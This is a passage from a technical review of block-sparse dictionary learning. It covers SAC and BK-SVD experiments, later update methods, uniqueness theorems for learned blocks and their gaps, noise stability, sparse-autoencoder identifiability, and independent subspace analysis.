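Coding can raise the error because OMP is greedy. In the earlier example with the signal (2.8, 0.6, 0), atoms 1 and 2 reproduce the signal exactly, but OMP picks atoms 1 and 3 and leaves an error of about 0.17. If the previous round had ended with the exact code, the new round would replace it with a worse one. In K-SVD, keeping the old code whenever it fits better prevents this.

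That safeguard can fail once SAC changes the partition. A signal whose atoms filled two blocks in the last round may need three or four under the new partition, so its old code is no longer allowed. SAC merges atoms without using the reconstruction error, and its merges do not always minimise the number of active blocks. One could reject every round that raises the error, but this might also reject a new partition that would lead to a lower error after a few more updates.

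K-SVD is not guaranteed to converge to a local minimum, a solution that no small change can improve, although Zelnik-Manor and colleagues write that it is. They argue that the error never rises, but this assumes that coding finds the best code every time. Even if the error never rises, the algorithm can settle at a point that is not a local minimum. The joint algorithm can be expected, at most, to reach a solution that its own steps no longer improve, which may be far from the best one.

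Theory gives some conditions for the coding step to succeed. *Block-Sparsity* (2008) proves that codes with at most $k$ active blocks are unique if and only if no nonzero code with at most $2k$ active blocks produces the zero vector. Whether an efficient algorithm finds that code depends on how similar the atoms are. *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals* (2009) measures this similarity between blocks by the block-coherence and within a block by the sub-coherence. BK-SVD returns perpendicular atoms for each block, so the sub-coherence is always zero. But its update doesn't limit the similarity between blocks, so two blocks can become similar enough to cause errors in the coding step.

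### How often the true blocks are found

To test the whole algorithm, Zelnik-Manor and colleagues used the same kind of synthetic data as in their test of SAC, mostly with two blocks per signal. This time they gave the algorithm only the signals and the values of $k$ and $s$, so it had to find both the dictionary and the partition.

They matched each learned block with the closest true block, using each true block only once. If the columns of $S_1$ and $S_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two blocks of sizes $s_1$ and $s_2$, the distance between the blocks is

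$$\text{Dist}(S_1,S_2)=\sqrt{1-\frac{\|S_1^\top S_2\|_F^2}{\max(s_1,s_2)}}.$$

The limit for recovery was again 0.01, so if two of the three directions are exactly right, the third can be off by only about one degree.

Without noise, the algorithm recovered 93% of the blocks after 250 rounds, an average of between 18 and 19 out of 20. SAC found every block when given the true dictionary, so the missing 7% comes from having to learn the dictionary as well.

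K-SVD failed to recover the dictionary on the same data, although it could use up to eight atoms per signal. The true dictionary would have fit the data perfectly within that limit, because each signal needed only two blocks of three atoms. So K-SVD failed because its search got stuck, and the block constraint helped by guiding the search.

BK-SVD with a fixed partition consistently failed too. Fixing the partition wouldn't hurt a perfect search, but in practice blocks that mix directions from several true blocks can stay mixed, as in the two-plane example. Adding SAC also greatly reduced the reconstruction error.

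#### Noise and the number of active blocks

On noisy data, the joint algorithm had a lower error than K-SVD and recovered more blocks when the signal-to-noise ratio was above 10 decibels. At 10 decibels or below, K-SVD had the lower error. Zelnik-Manor and colleagues explain that this much noise removes the block structure from the data, and point out that K-SVD even had a lower error than a comparison method given the true dictionary and partition.

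Their own test of SAC is evidence against this explanation. With the true dictionary, SAC recovered the blocks at much higher noise levels, down to nearly −5 decibels, so the block structure was still present at 10 decibels.

The way they measured the error is a better explanation. They compared each reconstruction with the noisy signal, so reproducing noise lowers a method's error. At 10 decibels, the noise has a tenth of the signal's power and is spread evenly over 30 dimensions. Two blocks of three atoms cover six of these dimensions, so even the true blocks leave about four fifths of the noise unexplained, which gives a normalised error of about 0.27. K-SVD can choose any eight atoms, so it can reproduce more of the noise. The crossover at 10 decibels is therefore weak evidence about when the blocks become impossible to find.

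The number of active blocks also limits the method. Without noise, its performance was close to that of the comparison method and better than that of K-SVD for up to three blocks per signal. With four or more, it was no longer close to the comparison method or better than K-SVD, even though K-SVD was limited to eight atoms per signal and four blocks contain 12. SAC with the true dictionary still found every block at $k=5$, so learning the dictionary fails before grouping does.

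#### Images

The journal version adds tests on photographs, where nobody knows the true blocks, so the tests can compare only errors. In one test, the researchers trained three dictionaries of 96 atoms on 2,300 image patches of 8 by 8 pixels. K-SVD could use six atoms per patch, and the block methods could use two blocks of up to three atoms each.

| Method | Error on the training patches |
|---|---|
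| K-SVD | 0.0363 |
| BK-SVD with a fixed partition | 0.0384 |
| SAC and BK-SVD | 0.0329 |

The joint algorithm's error was about 9% lower than K-SVD's, while the error of BK-SVD with a fixed partition was about 6% higher than K-SVD's. According to the paper's introduction, BK-SVD improves on K-SVD even with a random fixed partition, but it did not here. The joint algorithm also had a lower error than K-SVD when the researchers trained on one image and tested on another. As in the synthetic test, its advantage must come from a better search, since K-SVD could choose any six atoms, including the ones in two learned blocks.

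### Why the starting dictionary matters

Zelnik-Manor and colleagues also tested BK-SVD without SAC, giving it what they call the true partition and a poor starting dictionary in which each block was a random mixture of two true blocks. With two blocks per signal, BK-SVD recovered at most about 14% of the blocks, even after 250 iterations, and updating the atoms one by one did worse.

Knowing the true partition helped little, because the atoms of any dictionary with blocks of three can be renumbered to fit it. BK-SVD still had to learn where the blocks lie, starting from a dictionary in which each block pointed towards two true blocks at once.

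SAC needs a reasonable dictionary for a similar reason. Suppose an atom lies mostly in true block A and slightly in B. OMP picks it mainly for signals that contain A, so the signals that use it overlap most with those that use the other atoms in A, and SAC puts it in the right block. Most of the signals in the next SVD then contain A, which moves the atom further into A.

An atom halfway between two true blocks, A and B, gets picked for signals from both, so the overlaps no longer show which block it belongs to. If SAC groups it with two correct atoms of A, the resulting block's distance from A is about 0.41, far above the limit of 0.01. That block is also picked for signals from B, so the next SVD may not correct it. Grouping can therefore succeed only once each atom lies mostly inside one true block.

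K-SVD is a sensible way to get such a start. When every atom lies inside a true block and each block has three independent atoms, six atoms are enough to code every signal exactly. Atoms that mix blocks usually make the fit worse, so minimizing the error favors moving away from them, even though K-SVD uses no information about blocks.

Zelnik-Manor and colleagues report similar results, with slightly slower convergence, when the initial dictionary consists of randomly chosen signals, each a mixture of two blocks. The initial dictionary therefore doesn't have to be good, as long as the alternation can improve it before the mistakes become fixed. Random weights probably help, because most signals contain more of one block than of the other.

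Kumar and Sinha show that a fixed partition can work if it comes from a good start. In tests on synthetic data built to suit their grouping rule, they ran K-SVD, grouped the most correlated atoms once, and then updated only the dictionary. Their error was already lower than that of SAC with BK-SVD early in training, 0.026 compared with 0.036, and it stayed lower. With signals made from five blocks, it was 0.138 compared with 0.203, although the codes could use only three blocks, so neither method could have fitted these signals perfectly. Applying the rule again after a BK-SVD pass would have been a mistake, because the SVD makes the atoms within a block perpendicular and so removes the correlations the rule depends on.

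### Later changes to the update

#### Least squares and one signal at a time

The SVD updates a block's atoms and weights together, but one can also keep all the codes fixed and solve for the whole dictionary at once. Eksioglu does this by least squares in *Dictionary Learning for Block-Sparse Signals*. Each round computes ordinary sparse codes, groups the atoms, computes block-sparse codes, and finds the dictionary that best reconstructs the signals from those codes. The method adds a fixed penalty for each active block instead of allowing exactly $k$ blocks per signal, so signals can use different numbers of blocks.

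All the methods so far go through the entire dataset before changing the dictionary. Eksioglu also gives an online version, block recursive least squares, which handles one signal at a time. After coding signal $x_t$ as $w_t$, it computes the error $r=x_t-Dw_t$ and corrects the dictionary by

$$D\leftarrow D+\alpha\,r\,u^\top,\qquad u=Cw_t,\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+w_t^\top u}.$$

The matrix $C$ summarises how much earlier codes have used each atom, and the method can gradually discount old signals. Atoms that have been used little generally move more. The method also re-estimates the partition after every signal, using all the codes so far. It can therefore correct a grouping early, but this adds a clustering step for each signal.

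Eksioglu compared this version with K-SVD and other methods by counting how many individual atoms each one identified. Because of the within-block ambiguity, a method could find every subspace correctly and still score zero.

#### Choosing the signals during the update

BK-SVD fixes the list of signals that use a block before it updates the block. If the list is wrong, the SVD fits the wrong signals, and the error can persist until the next coding step. In *Sequential structured dictionary learning for block sparse representations*, Seghouane, Iqbal and Abed-Meraim let the list change during the update. They assume the partition is known, require perpendicular atoms within each block, and add a penalty proportional to the length of the block's weight vector.

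For block $j$ with $p_j$ atoms, let $e_i$ be what remains of signal $i$ after subtracting all the other blocks. The new weights are

$$x_{ij}=\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\lambda\sqrt{p_j}}{2\,\|D_j^\top e_i\|_2}\right)D_j^\top e_i,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With four atoms and $\lambda=1$, a weight vector of length 4 shrinks by a quarter to length 3, while one of length 0.8 becomes zero and the signal stops using the block. A signal that did not use the block before can also start using it. The method then finds the best perpendicular atoms for these weights with an SVD, and repeats both steps until the block stops changing.

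Each step exactly minimises the same penalised objective while everything else stays fixed, so the objective can never increase. Algorithms based on OMP have no such guarantee. The method can still get stuck in a poor solution, and it does not learn the partition.

In synthetic tests where the noise had as much power as the signal, it was faster and had lower errors than K-SVD and BK-SVD. The table shows results for signals made from two and from five blocks.

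| Method | Error, 2 blocks | Error, 5 blocks | Time, 2 blocks | Time, 5 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SVD | 0.940 | 0.987 | 9.9 s | 13.7 s |
| BK-SVD | 0.913 | 0.960 | 4.8 s | 10.2 s |
| Seghouane and colleagues | 0.801 | 0.789 | 3.6 s | 3.5 s |

With ten times as much noise power and two blocks, the errors were 2.69 for K-SVD, 2.32 for BK-SVD and 1.35 for the new method. All three are worse than returning zero for every signal, which would give an error of 1. These errors must be relative to the clean signals, because a least-squares fit to the noisy ones could not have an error above 1. The penalty shrinks the weights, which reduces how much noise a code reproduces, so part of the improvement probably comes from the penalty and would appear even with the same blocks. On seven photographs, each tested with two and three active blocks, the new method had the lowest error in all 14 comparisons.

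All these methods minimise squared errors, so a few extreme signals can pull a block towards them. Seghouane's *Robust Structured Dictionary Learning for Block Sparse Representations Using alpha-Divergence* replaces the squared error with a measure less sensitive to such outliers.

#### Penalties for similar atoms

Other methods penalise atoms that point in similar directions. In *Block and Group Regularized Sparse Modeling for Dictionary Learning*, Chi, Ali and colleagues (2013) train all blocks together and penalise similarity between atoms in the same block. BSIK-SVD, by Zhang and colleagues, uses an incoherence penalty and also learns the partition.

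Penalizing similarity between atoms in the same block adds little to BK-SVD, which already makes those atoms orthogonal. The penalty can keep a block's atoms from being nearly parallel, but among bases that span the same subspace, it only favors some bases over others. Penalizing similarity between different blocks would help the partition more, because similar blocks are easy to confuse during coding.

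### An application to mixed images

Blind source separation tries to recover several sources, such as voices or images, from recordings that mix them in unknown proportions. *Blind Source Separation Based on Sparsity* (Li, 2019), a student project posted online in 2025, applies SAC and BK-SVD to this problem. The method learns a separate dictionary for each source from image patches. In every round, it regroups the dictionary's atoms into blocks, updates the atoms, uses the dictionary to improve the estimate of the source, and then re-estimates the mixing proportions.

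Li mixed four images, added various amounts of noise, and measured how strongly the recovered images correlated with the originals. The dictionaries had 256 atoms in blocks of up to three atoms, and each patch used two blocks. Above a signal-to-noise ratio of about 13 decibels, the block method recovered the images better than both K-SVD and a method with a fixed wavelet dictionary. Below that, all three performed similarly.

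The block method took 389 seconds, compared with 238 for K-SVD and four for the fixed dictionary. Li blames the clustering step. In a standard implementation, its running time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the number of atoms would make the clustering take eight times as long.

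## When the block size is known, do the data determine the blocks?

Even a perfect search cannot find the right blocks if others fit the data equally well. For blocks that all have the same known size, Kong and Lucey give conditions under which only one answer fits, up to harmless changes.

### The block uniqueness theorem

Let the true dictionary $A$ have $m$ blocks of $s$ atoms each, and let $A_i$ hold the atoms of block $i$. Each signal uses at most $k$ blocks, with $k$ smaller than $m$. Let $B$ be a competing dictionary, also with $m$ blocks of $s$ atoms. The theorem makes two assumptions:

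1. No two different $k$-block-sparse codes give the same signal under $A$.
2. Every signal that $A$ produces from a $k$-block-sparse code also has a $k$-block-sparse code under $B$.

Then

$$A_i=B_{\pi(i)}\,T_i\quad\text{for every block } i,$$

where $\pi$ reorders the blocks and each $T_i$ is an invertible $s\times s$ matrix. Every true block spans the same subspace as exactly one block of $B$. Only the two changes that never affect the fit remain possible.

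The theorem also implies that the data determine the partition. Suppose $B$ had the same atoms as $A$ but grouped them differently, so that one of its blocks contained an atom from $A_1$ and an atom from $A_2$. By the theorem, that block spans the same subspace as a single true block, so this subspace would contain both atoms. This is impossible because assumption 1 implies that the subspaces of two true blocks intersect only at the origin.

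Assumption 1 is the familiar condition that no nonzero code with at most $2k$ active blocks produces the zero vector. Kong and Lucey write it as a restricted isometry property, which requires some $\delta<1$ such that

$$(1-\delta)\|c\|^2\le\|Ac\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|c\|^2$$

for every code $c$ with at most $2k$ active blocks. The lower bound keeps $Ac$ away from zero. The upper bound adds nothing essential, since multiplying $A$ by a suitable number always achieves it.

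The theorem does not require $B$ to satisfy any condition like assumption 1. This makes it much more useful, because $B$ is whatever dictionary a training run returns, and checking assumption 1 for a given dictionary is NP-hard.

When $s=1$, each $T_i$ is a single number, so only the order and scale of the atoms are undetermined. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved this result for ordinary dictionary learning in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* Kong and Lucey follow that proof, replacing atoms with blocks.

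### Matching combinations of blocks

The proof is easiest when each signal uses one block. Every vector in the subspace spanned by $A_1$ must then lie in the span of some block of $B$. If $s=2$, this subspace is a plane. Each block of $B$ has only two atoms, so it shares at most a line with this plane unless it spans the same plane. Finitely many lines cannot cover a plane, so some block of $B$ must span it. The same argument works for larger blocks, because a subspace is never a union of finitely many smaller subspaces. Two true blocks cannot match the same block of $B$, because they would then span the same subspace.

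Kong and Lucey's argument for this case has a gap. They add two signals from the same true block and conclude that the sum of their codes under $B$ uses only one block. But assumption 2 guarantees only that the combined signal has some one-block code, which may differ from that sum because $B$ may allow several codes for one signal. The result still holds, because their argument for general $k$ also covers $k=1$.

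For general $k$, the proof first matches combinations of blocks. Fix $k$ true blocks. A signal made from them has a code of $ks$ coefficients, and $B$ reproduces the signal with $k$ of its own blocks. The colour of the code is the set of blocks that $B$ uses. There are infinitely many codes but only $\binom{m}{k}$ colours. Kong and Lucey use Ramsey theory, which studies the patterns that appear in every colouring of a large enough set, to show that two values can be chosen for each coefficient so that all $2^{ks}$ codes built from these values have the same colour.

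With two coefficients and two colours, three values for the first coefficient and seven for the second are enough. Every colouring of this 21-point grid contains a rectangle whose four corners have the same colour. Suppose the corners are (1, 4), (1, 9), (2, 4) and (2, 9). The codes (1, 4) and (1, 9) differ only in the second coefficient, so their signals differ by five times the second atom. Both signals lie in the span of the same blocks of $B$, so the second atom does too. The same argument applied to (1, 4) and (2, 4) shows that the first atom also lies in this span.

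In general, all $ks$ atoms of the chosen true blocks lie in the span of $k$ blocks of $B$. Assumption 1 makes these atoms linearly independent, so they span $ks$ dimensions, and $k$ blocks of $B$ cannot span more. The two spans are therefore equal. (The paper misprints this dimension as the number of active blocks times the total number of blocks, instead of times the block size.)

### From combinations to single blocks

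Matching combinations is enough to find single blocks, even if no block ever appears alone. Take three planes in six dimensions. Plane 1 contains the vectors that are zero outside entries 1 and 2, plane 2 those that are zero outside entries 3 and 4, and plane 3 those that are zero outside entries 5 and 6. Every signal uses two planes, as (3, 4, 0, 0, 1, 2) does. The matching step might give this result:

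| True planes | Blocks of $B$ with the same span |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

Block 1 of $B$ appears in the last two rows, so it lies both in the span of planes 1 and 3 and in the span of planes 2 and 3. These spans have only plane 3 in common, so block 1 spans plane 3. By the same reasoning, block 2 spans plane 1 and block 3 spans plane 2. Hillar and Sommer work through this arrangement with three single atoms in three dimensions.

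The general proof removes one block at a time. Take any $k-1$ blocks of $B$ and form two sets by adding either of two other blocks, $p$ or $q$. Each set has the same span as some set of $k$ true blocks. If these two sets of true blocks share $r$ blocks, then by assumption 1 their spans intersect exactly in the span of the $r$ shared blocks.

Kong and Lucey state that $r=k-1$ because the two sets of true blocks are different. This only proves that $r$ is at most $k-1$. For $k=2$, the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} are different but share no block at all. Counting dimensions rules this out. The intersection contains the $k-1$ blocks of $B$ that were there before $p$ or $q$. Their atoms are linearly independent, because any $k$ blocks of $B$ span $ks$ dimensions, so these blocks span $(k-1)s$ dimensions. The intersection has $rs$ dimensions, which gives

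$$rs\ge(k-1)s,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\ge k-1.$$

Hence $r=k-1$, and the $k-1$ blocks of $B$ have the same span as $k-1$ true blocks. Repeating the step shows that each single block of $B$ has the same span as a true block. Hillar and Sommer include this count in their proof for atoms. For blocks, the count requires them all to have the same size, since otherwise the dimension of the intersection would not determine how many blocks it contains.

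### What has to occur in the data

Assumption 2 covers every combination of $k$ blocks with every possible set of coefficients. No real dataset contains all of these, and some omissions destroy uniqueness.

Suppose planes 1 and 2 always appear together, while plane 3 always appears alone. The signals from planes 1 and 2 fill a four-dimensional space, and the data don't determine how to divide it into two planes. Another dictionary could pair entry 1 with entry 3 and entry 2 with entry 4. The signal (3, 4, 1, 2, 0, 0) uses two blocks under either partition, and both partitions fit the data perfectly.

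Adding signals from plane 1 alone does not rule out the regrouping if each signal may use two blocks. The signal (3, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0) needs one true block or two regrouped blocks, and both are within the limit. Minimising the total number of active blocks, which is SAC's objective, would favour the true partition. Signals that combine planes 1 and 3 rule out the regrouping even without this minimisation, because (3, 4, 0, 0, 1, 2) would need three regrouped blocks.

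Even then, the data do not determine plane 2 if it appears only together with plane 1. One can replace plane 2's atom along entry 3 with an atom that points equally along entries 1 and 3, and change the coefficients of plane 1 to compensate.

Whether the data determine the blocks also depends on the coefficients. If the second coefficient of plane 1 is always twice the first, all its signals lie on the line through (1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0). A block of $B$ can then represent them with one atom along this line, and its other atom can point anywhere, so the data determine the line but not the plane.

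The data may not determine the blocks even when the coefficients span each plane. Suppose each signal uses one block, and signals from plane 1 have a nonzero coefficient on atom 1 or atom 2 but never on both. Signals from plane 2 follow the same pattern with atoms 3 and 4. The signals from each plane span it, but each signal uses only one atom, so any pairing of the four atoms fits the data. These planes are reducible in the sense of Engels and colleagues.

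The proof needs the coefficients to span the block even after $B$ divides the signals among its own combinations. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ran into the same problem with single atoms in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They first required that codes with the same active atoms vary in every direction and include $k$ linearly independent ones. Formalising their proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra showed that this requirement was too weak, because a second autoencoder might use different sets of atoms for those $k$ codes. The corrected version requires the codes to have at least a minimum density throughout some region of positive volume. If such a region is divided into finitely many parts, at least one part still contains $k$ linearly independent codes.

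A direct block version of this condition would exclude a circle of fixed radius, since a circle has no area. Nelson and colleagues consider it pathological for $k$ coefficients to represent fewer than $k$ degrees of freedom in the data. This case is ordinary for multidimensional features. For example, a position on a circle has two coordinates but only one degree of freedom. Exact uniqueness does not require area. If we divide a full circle into finitely many parts, some part contains infinitely many points, and any two of them that are not opposite each other span the plane.

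### How many signals are enough

Hillar and Sommer's revised proof replaces Ramsey theory with a simpler argument that needs far fewer signals. If three vectors in a plane, no two of them parallel, are each given one of two colours, two of them must share a colour, and those two span the plane. Three signals can therefore replace the 21-point grid. For $m$ atoms with $k$ active, Hillar and Sommer show that $k\binom{m}{k}$ suitably chosen codes for each combination are enough for any dictionary that satisfies assumption 1. If the codes are random, $k+1$ per combination are enough with probability one.

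The same reasoning works for blocks of equal size $s$ if we count dimensions instead of atoms. A combination of $k$ blocks spans $ks$ dimensions. With $(ks-1)\binom{m}{k}+1$ signals per combination, at least $ks$ of them must share a colour, and if any $ks$ of the codes are linearly independent, those signals span the whole combination. With random codes, $ks+1$ signals per combination suffice, because $ks+1$ random signals are linearly dependent only if they all come from the same combination, so $B$ cannot mix combinations without leaving some signals unexplained.

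The table gives these counts for the sizes used by Zelnik-Manor and colleagues, with 60 atoms treated either individually or as 20 blocks of three.

| | Single atoms, 6 active | Blocks of three, 2 active |
|---|---|---|
| Possible combinations | 50,063,860 | 190 |
| Sufficient signals, chosen codes | $1.5\times10^{16}$ | 180,690 |
| Sufficient signals, random codes | 350 million | 1,330 |

These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary. Hillar and Sommer point out that computer experiments succeed with less data than their bounds require.

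If each signal uses only one block, Silva and colleagues show that $s+1$ signals per block are enough, which is 80 signals for 20 blocks of three. Their proof uses a method that tests every group of four signals. Four signals from one block span only three dimensions, while four from different blocks normally span four. The method is impractical because 5,000 signals contain about $2.6\times10^{13}$ groups of four.

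The word "normally" here assumes that signals from different blocks never line up by accident. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* objects to an earlier non-degeneracy condition because it "basically means that uniqueness is assumed from the start". With random coefficients from a continuous distribution, such accidents have probability zero, so the objection matters mainly for less varied data.

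Not every combination has to occur, either. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar prove that a much smaller collection of combinations can be enough for single atoms. For each atom, the combinations containing it must have no other atom in common, and every atom must belong to the same number of combinations.

For example, if nine atoms are arranged in a three-by-three grid and the only combinations used are the three rows and three columns, each atom is the only one that its row and column share. These six combinations therefore suffice, out of 84 ways to choose three atoms from nine. Plane 2 in the earlier example fails the corresponding test for blocks, because every combination that contained it also contained plane 1.

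Garfinkle and Hillar also weaken assumption 1 by requiring codes to be unique only across the combinations of atoms that occur. A dictionary can therefore be identifiable even if some unused combinations are linearly dependent.

### What survives noise

The intersection step fails when the data are noisy. If two four-dimensional subspaces of a 30-dimensional space share a plane, a slight error in each will generally leave them sharing only the origin. A proof for noisy data must therefore use directions close to both subspaces, and such directions can be far from the true intersection. For example, two lines one degree apart meet only at the origin, but a point halfway between them at distance 1 from the origin is within 0.009 of both.

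Garfinkle and Hillar bound this effect for single atoms. Under their conditions on the data, if a dictionary $B$ has $k$-sparse codes that reproduce every noiseless signal to within $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, then each true atom is within $C\varepsilon$ of an atom of $B$, up to order and scale. The constant $C$ is large when the spans of different combinations of atoms lie close together. If each measured signal contains noise of length at most $\eta$, and $B$ fits the measurements to within $\eta$, then $\varepsilon$ is at most $2\eta$.

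The result allows $B$ to have more atoms than the true dictionary. In the grid example, if $B$ has ten atoms instead of nine, the theorem guarantees that it contains at least eight of the true ones. A similar guarantee holds when the method minimises the total number of nonzero coefficients instead of limiting each signal to $k$. The bounds assume the worst possible noise, and Garfinkle and Hillar leave open how much better the result would be for random noise.

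Nelson and colleagues compare two trained sparse autoencoders with each other rather than with the ground truth. Their theorem assumes that both reconstruct every activation to within $\varepsilon$, that $\varepsilon$ is small enough, and that the density condition holds. It also assumes that, for each atom, two of the combinations that occur share only that atom, and that the atoms in any two combinations that occur are far enough from linear dependence. Under these assumptions, the two autoencoders have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign, and the differences shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

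The limit on $\varepsilon$ is very strict. With 40 active latents and activations of length one, as in their experiments, the limit is about 0.01 even with the most favourable values of the other constants. The lowest average squared error they report for the small language model Pythia-160M is 0.148, which corresponds to an error of about 0.38. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to their autoencoders for real language models, but it shows that uniqueness doesn't require exact reconstruction.

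Neither of these results covers blocks, and neither applies directly to the individual atoms of a block-structured dictionary. Atoms in the same block normally appear in the same combinations, so the data do not identify them individually.

A version for blocks looks feasible, because both proofs first match the spans of whole combinations and then intersect those spans. It would have to bound the distance between subspaces instead of between atoms, and it would need a condition on the coefficients that allows features such as circles.

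### A unique solution can still be hard to find

If the data meet the conditions of a uniqueness theorem, and an algorithm finds a dictionary with the right number and size of blocks that reproduces every signal exactly using at most $k$ blocks per signal, those blocks are correct. The theorem does not provide a way to find such a dictionary.

In the synthetic experiments of Zelnik-Manor and colleagues, each of the 5,000 signals uses two random blocks, so each of the 190 pairs of blocks occurs about 26 times, and seven would suffice. Four random blocks of three atoms are also linearly independent in 30 dimensions, so assumption 1 holds. Without noise, the true dictionary is therefore almost certainly the only one with 20 blocks of three that fits perfectly. The search in their joint algorithm thus failed to find 7% of the blocks even though they were identifiable.

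Even when the dictionary and partition are known, finding a code with the fewest active blocks is NP-hard in general. A common remedy is to minimise the sum of the lengths of the blocks' coefficient vectors, which is a convex problem that computers can solve efficiently. For blocks with perpendicular atoms, *Block-Sparse Recovery via Convex Optimization* guarantees that this gives the right code if

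$$(2k-1)\,\mu<1,$$

where $\mu$ is the largest cosine of the angle between a vector in one block and a vector in another. With two active blocks, every pair of blocks must be more than 70.5 degrees apart. Uniqueness only requires that any four blocks be linearly independent, however small the angles between them. Twenty random blocks of three in 30 dimensions satisfy the condition for uniqueness but almost certainly fail the one for the convex method. Since the guarantee is only a sufficient condition, the method may still work on them.

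For single atoms, an efficient algorithm provably finds the dictionary in some cases. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* describes results for random codes in which about $r\log r$ signals suffice for $r$ atoms, provided that the number of active atoms per signal grows no faster than $\sqrt{r}$. These results depend on the random model and do not cover blocks.

Nelson and colleagues give evidence on how well autoencoder training finds a stable solution. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data from different random starts, matched their atoms, and compared them. They tested a standard autoencoder and a version that allowed negative coefficients, penalised combinations of atoms close to linear dependence, and computed each code in five steps instead of one. In the table, a cosine near 1 means the atoms are similar, and the last column gives the number of latents active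 in both autoencoders as a share of those active in either.

| Data | Autoencoder | Squared error | Mean cosine of matched atoms | Shared active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Standard | 0.447 | 0.606 | 11.3% |
| Synthetic | Modified | 0.001 | 0.999 | 99.7% |
| Pythia-160M | Standard | 0.166 | 0.813 | 39.8% |
| Pythia-160M | Modified | 0.148 | 0.797 | 37.5% |

On synthetic data, the modified autoencoders found nearly the same solution each time, but their error still exceeded the theorem's limit. On Pythia-160M, the modified autoencoders had the lower error but agreed slightly less between runs. Simply allowing negative coefficients gave the best agreement there, with a cosine of 0.873 and 63.1% shared latents, but the error rose to 0.177.

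Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle, but they acknowledge that the dictionaries may also be too small. The experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations. The synthetic data came from a sparse dictionary the same size as the learned one, so an exact solution existed. For a language model's activations, nobody knows whether any dictionary of that size would fit closely enough for the solution to be unique.

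## What can be determined when the number and size of the blocks are unknown?

Kong and Lucey's uniqueness theorem applies only when all blocks have the same known size. Without that knowledge, many partitions can fit the same data perfectly, because merging true blocks never makes the fit worse.

### Why a good fit does not settle the sizes

Suppose a dictionary has 20 true blocks of two atoms, each noiseless signal uses two of them, and the cap on block size is four. Put the 20 blocks into 10 pairs and treat each pair as one block of four. A signal that used two true blocks now uses two merged blocks, or just one if both true blocks ended up in the same pair. The atoms are the same as before and the number of active blocks has not risen, so the fit is still perfect with $k=2$. There are

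$$19\times17\times15\times\dots\times3\times1=654{,}729{,}075$$

ways to pair the blocks, and all of them fit. If some blocks may stay unpaired, the number of partitions that fit is nearly 24 billion.

With noise, the wrong partitions fit better than the true one. Suppose the signals have 30 entries and the noise is spread evenly over them. Two true blocks cover four dimensions and leave about 87% of the noise unexplained. Two merged blocks cover eight dimensions and leave at most about 73% of it, so their error is lower even though they describe the underlying signals no better.

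If each true block is split into two single atoms, a signal made from two true blocks needs four blocks, which is more than $k=2$ allows. A sensible rule for a fixed $k$ is therefore to choose the partition with the most blocks that still fits. Of the 24 billion partitions above, this is the true one. But if the user sets $k=4$, the 40 single atoms also fit, and the rule picks them instead. SAC's objective favors fewer, larger blocks, since merging any two blocks that ever occur together lowers the total number of active blocks.

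The rule also fails for two blocks that always occur together. It favours dividing their combined subspace over leaving it whole, but every division fits equally well. If only usage is considered, the data therefore determine only the combined subspace.

### Irreducible components

The coefficients can contain information that usage does not. Independent subspace analysis looks for statistically independent groups of coordinates and assumes that every group is present in every data vector. Theis's *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* lets the groups differ in size by requiring each to be irreducible, meaning that no invertible linear change of coordinates splits off a smaller part that is independent of the rest.

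Theis shows that any random vector with finite covariance and no Gaussian component has a unique decomposition into irreducible groups, up to the order of the groups and the basis within each. The analysis determines the group sizes, so they don't have to be specified beforehand. Gutch and Theis made irreducibility the key condition in *Independent Subspace Analysis Is Unique, Given Irreducibility* (2007) and returned to the proof in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (2012).

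Suppose two planes are active in every signal, and each contributes a point on a circle that is independent of the other plane's point. Sparsity cannot separate the planes, but independence can, because only the true division gives two independent parts. Gaussian coordinates are the exception because two independent ones with equal variance remain independent after any rotation, so the data do not determine their axes. Theis therefore groups all Gaussian coordinates into one part, whose subspace is unique.

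Irreducible groups can differ from the blocks that a sparse method would favor. If latitude and longitude are independent but always appear together, independent subspace analysis splits them, while sparsity favors keeping them in one block. Conversely, features that never occur together stay in one group, because the presence of one rules out the other and so makes them dependent. Engels and colleagues, however, count such features as reducible. Independent subspace analysis also cannot have more coordinates than the data have dimensions, so it could not find 60 atoms in 30 dimensions.

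In practice, even this approach requires the user to choose a threshold. The algorithm that Theis proposes looks for one rotation that makes a whole set of matrices block-diagonal, meaning that all nonzero entries lie in square blocks along the diagonal. Since blocks can always be merged into a coarser division, it looks for the division with the most blocks. With noise, no entry is exactly zero, so a strict search would return a single block. The algorithm therefore treats entries below the threshold as zero, though Theis admits that choosing the threshold is not trivial. In a test with 100 matrices of size 40 by 40 and about a third as much noise as signal, it correctly found ten blocks with sizes from one to six. The test supplied the matrices directly, which avoids the errors of estimating them from data.

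### Giving the original algorithm a wrong cap

Rosenblum and colleagues considered the case where the user knows only a range of possible block sizes. Capping the block size at the smallest value in the range rules out larger blocks. Capping it at the largest value makes OMP select too many atoms, because the algorithm also uses the cap to set that number, and the surplus atoms act as noise when SAC counts overlaps. Rosenblum and colleagues recommend setting the two numbers separately, with the cap at the largest size and the number of selected atoms at $k$ times the smallest.

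They tested this on two dictionaries of 60 atoms. The first had 12 blocks of three atoms and 12 blocks of two. The second had 30 blocks of two, but the maximum block size was set to three. On the first, selecting fewer atoms gave better results, as they expected. On the second, the algorithm recovered a considerable part of the blocks despite the incorrect maximum. In both cases it recovered a smaller share than it had with equal blocks of three, which they attributed to the small block sizes.

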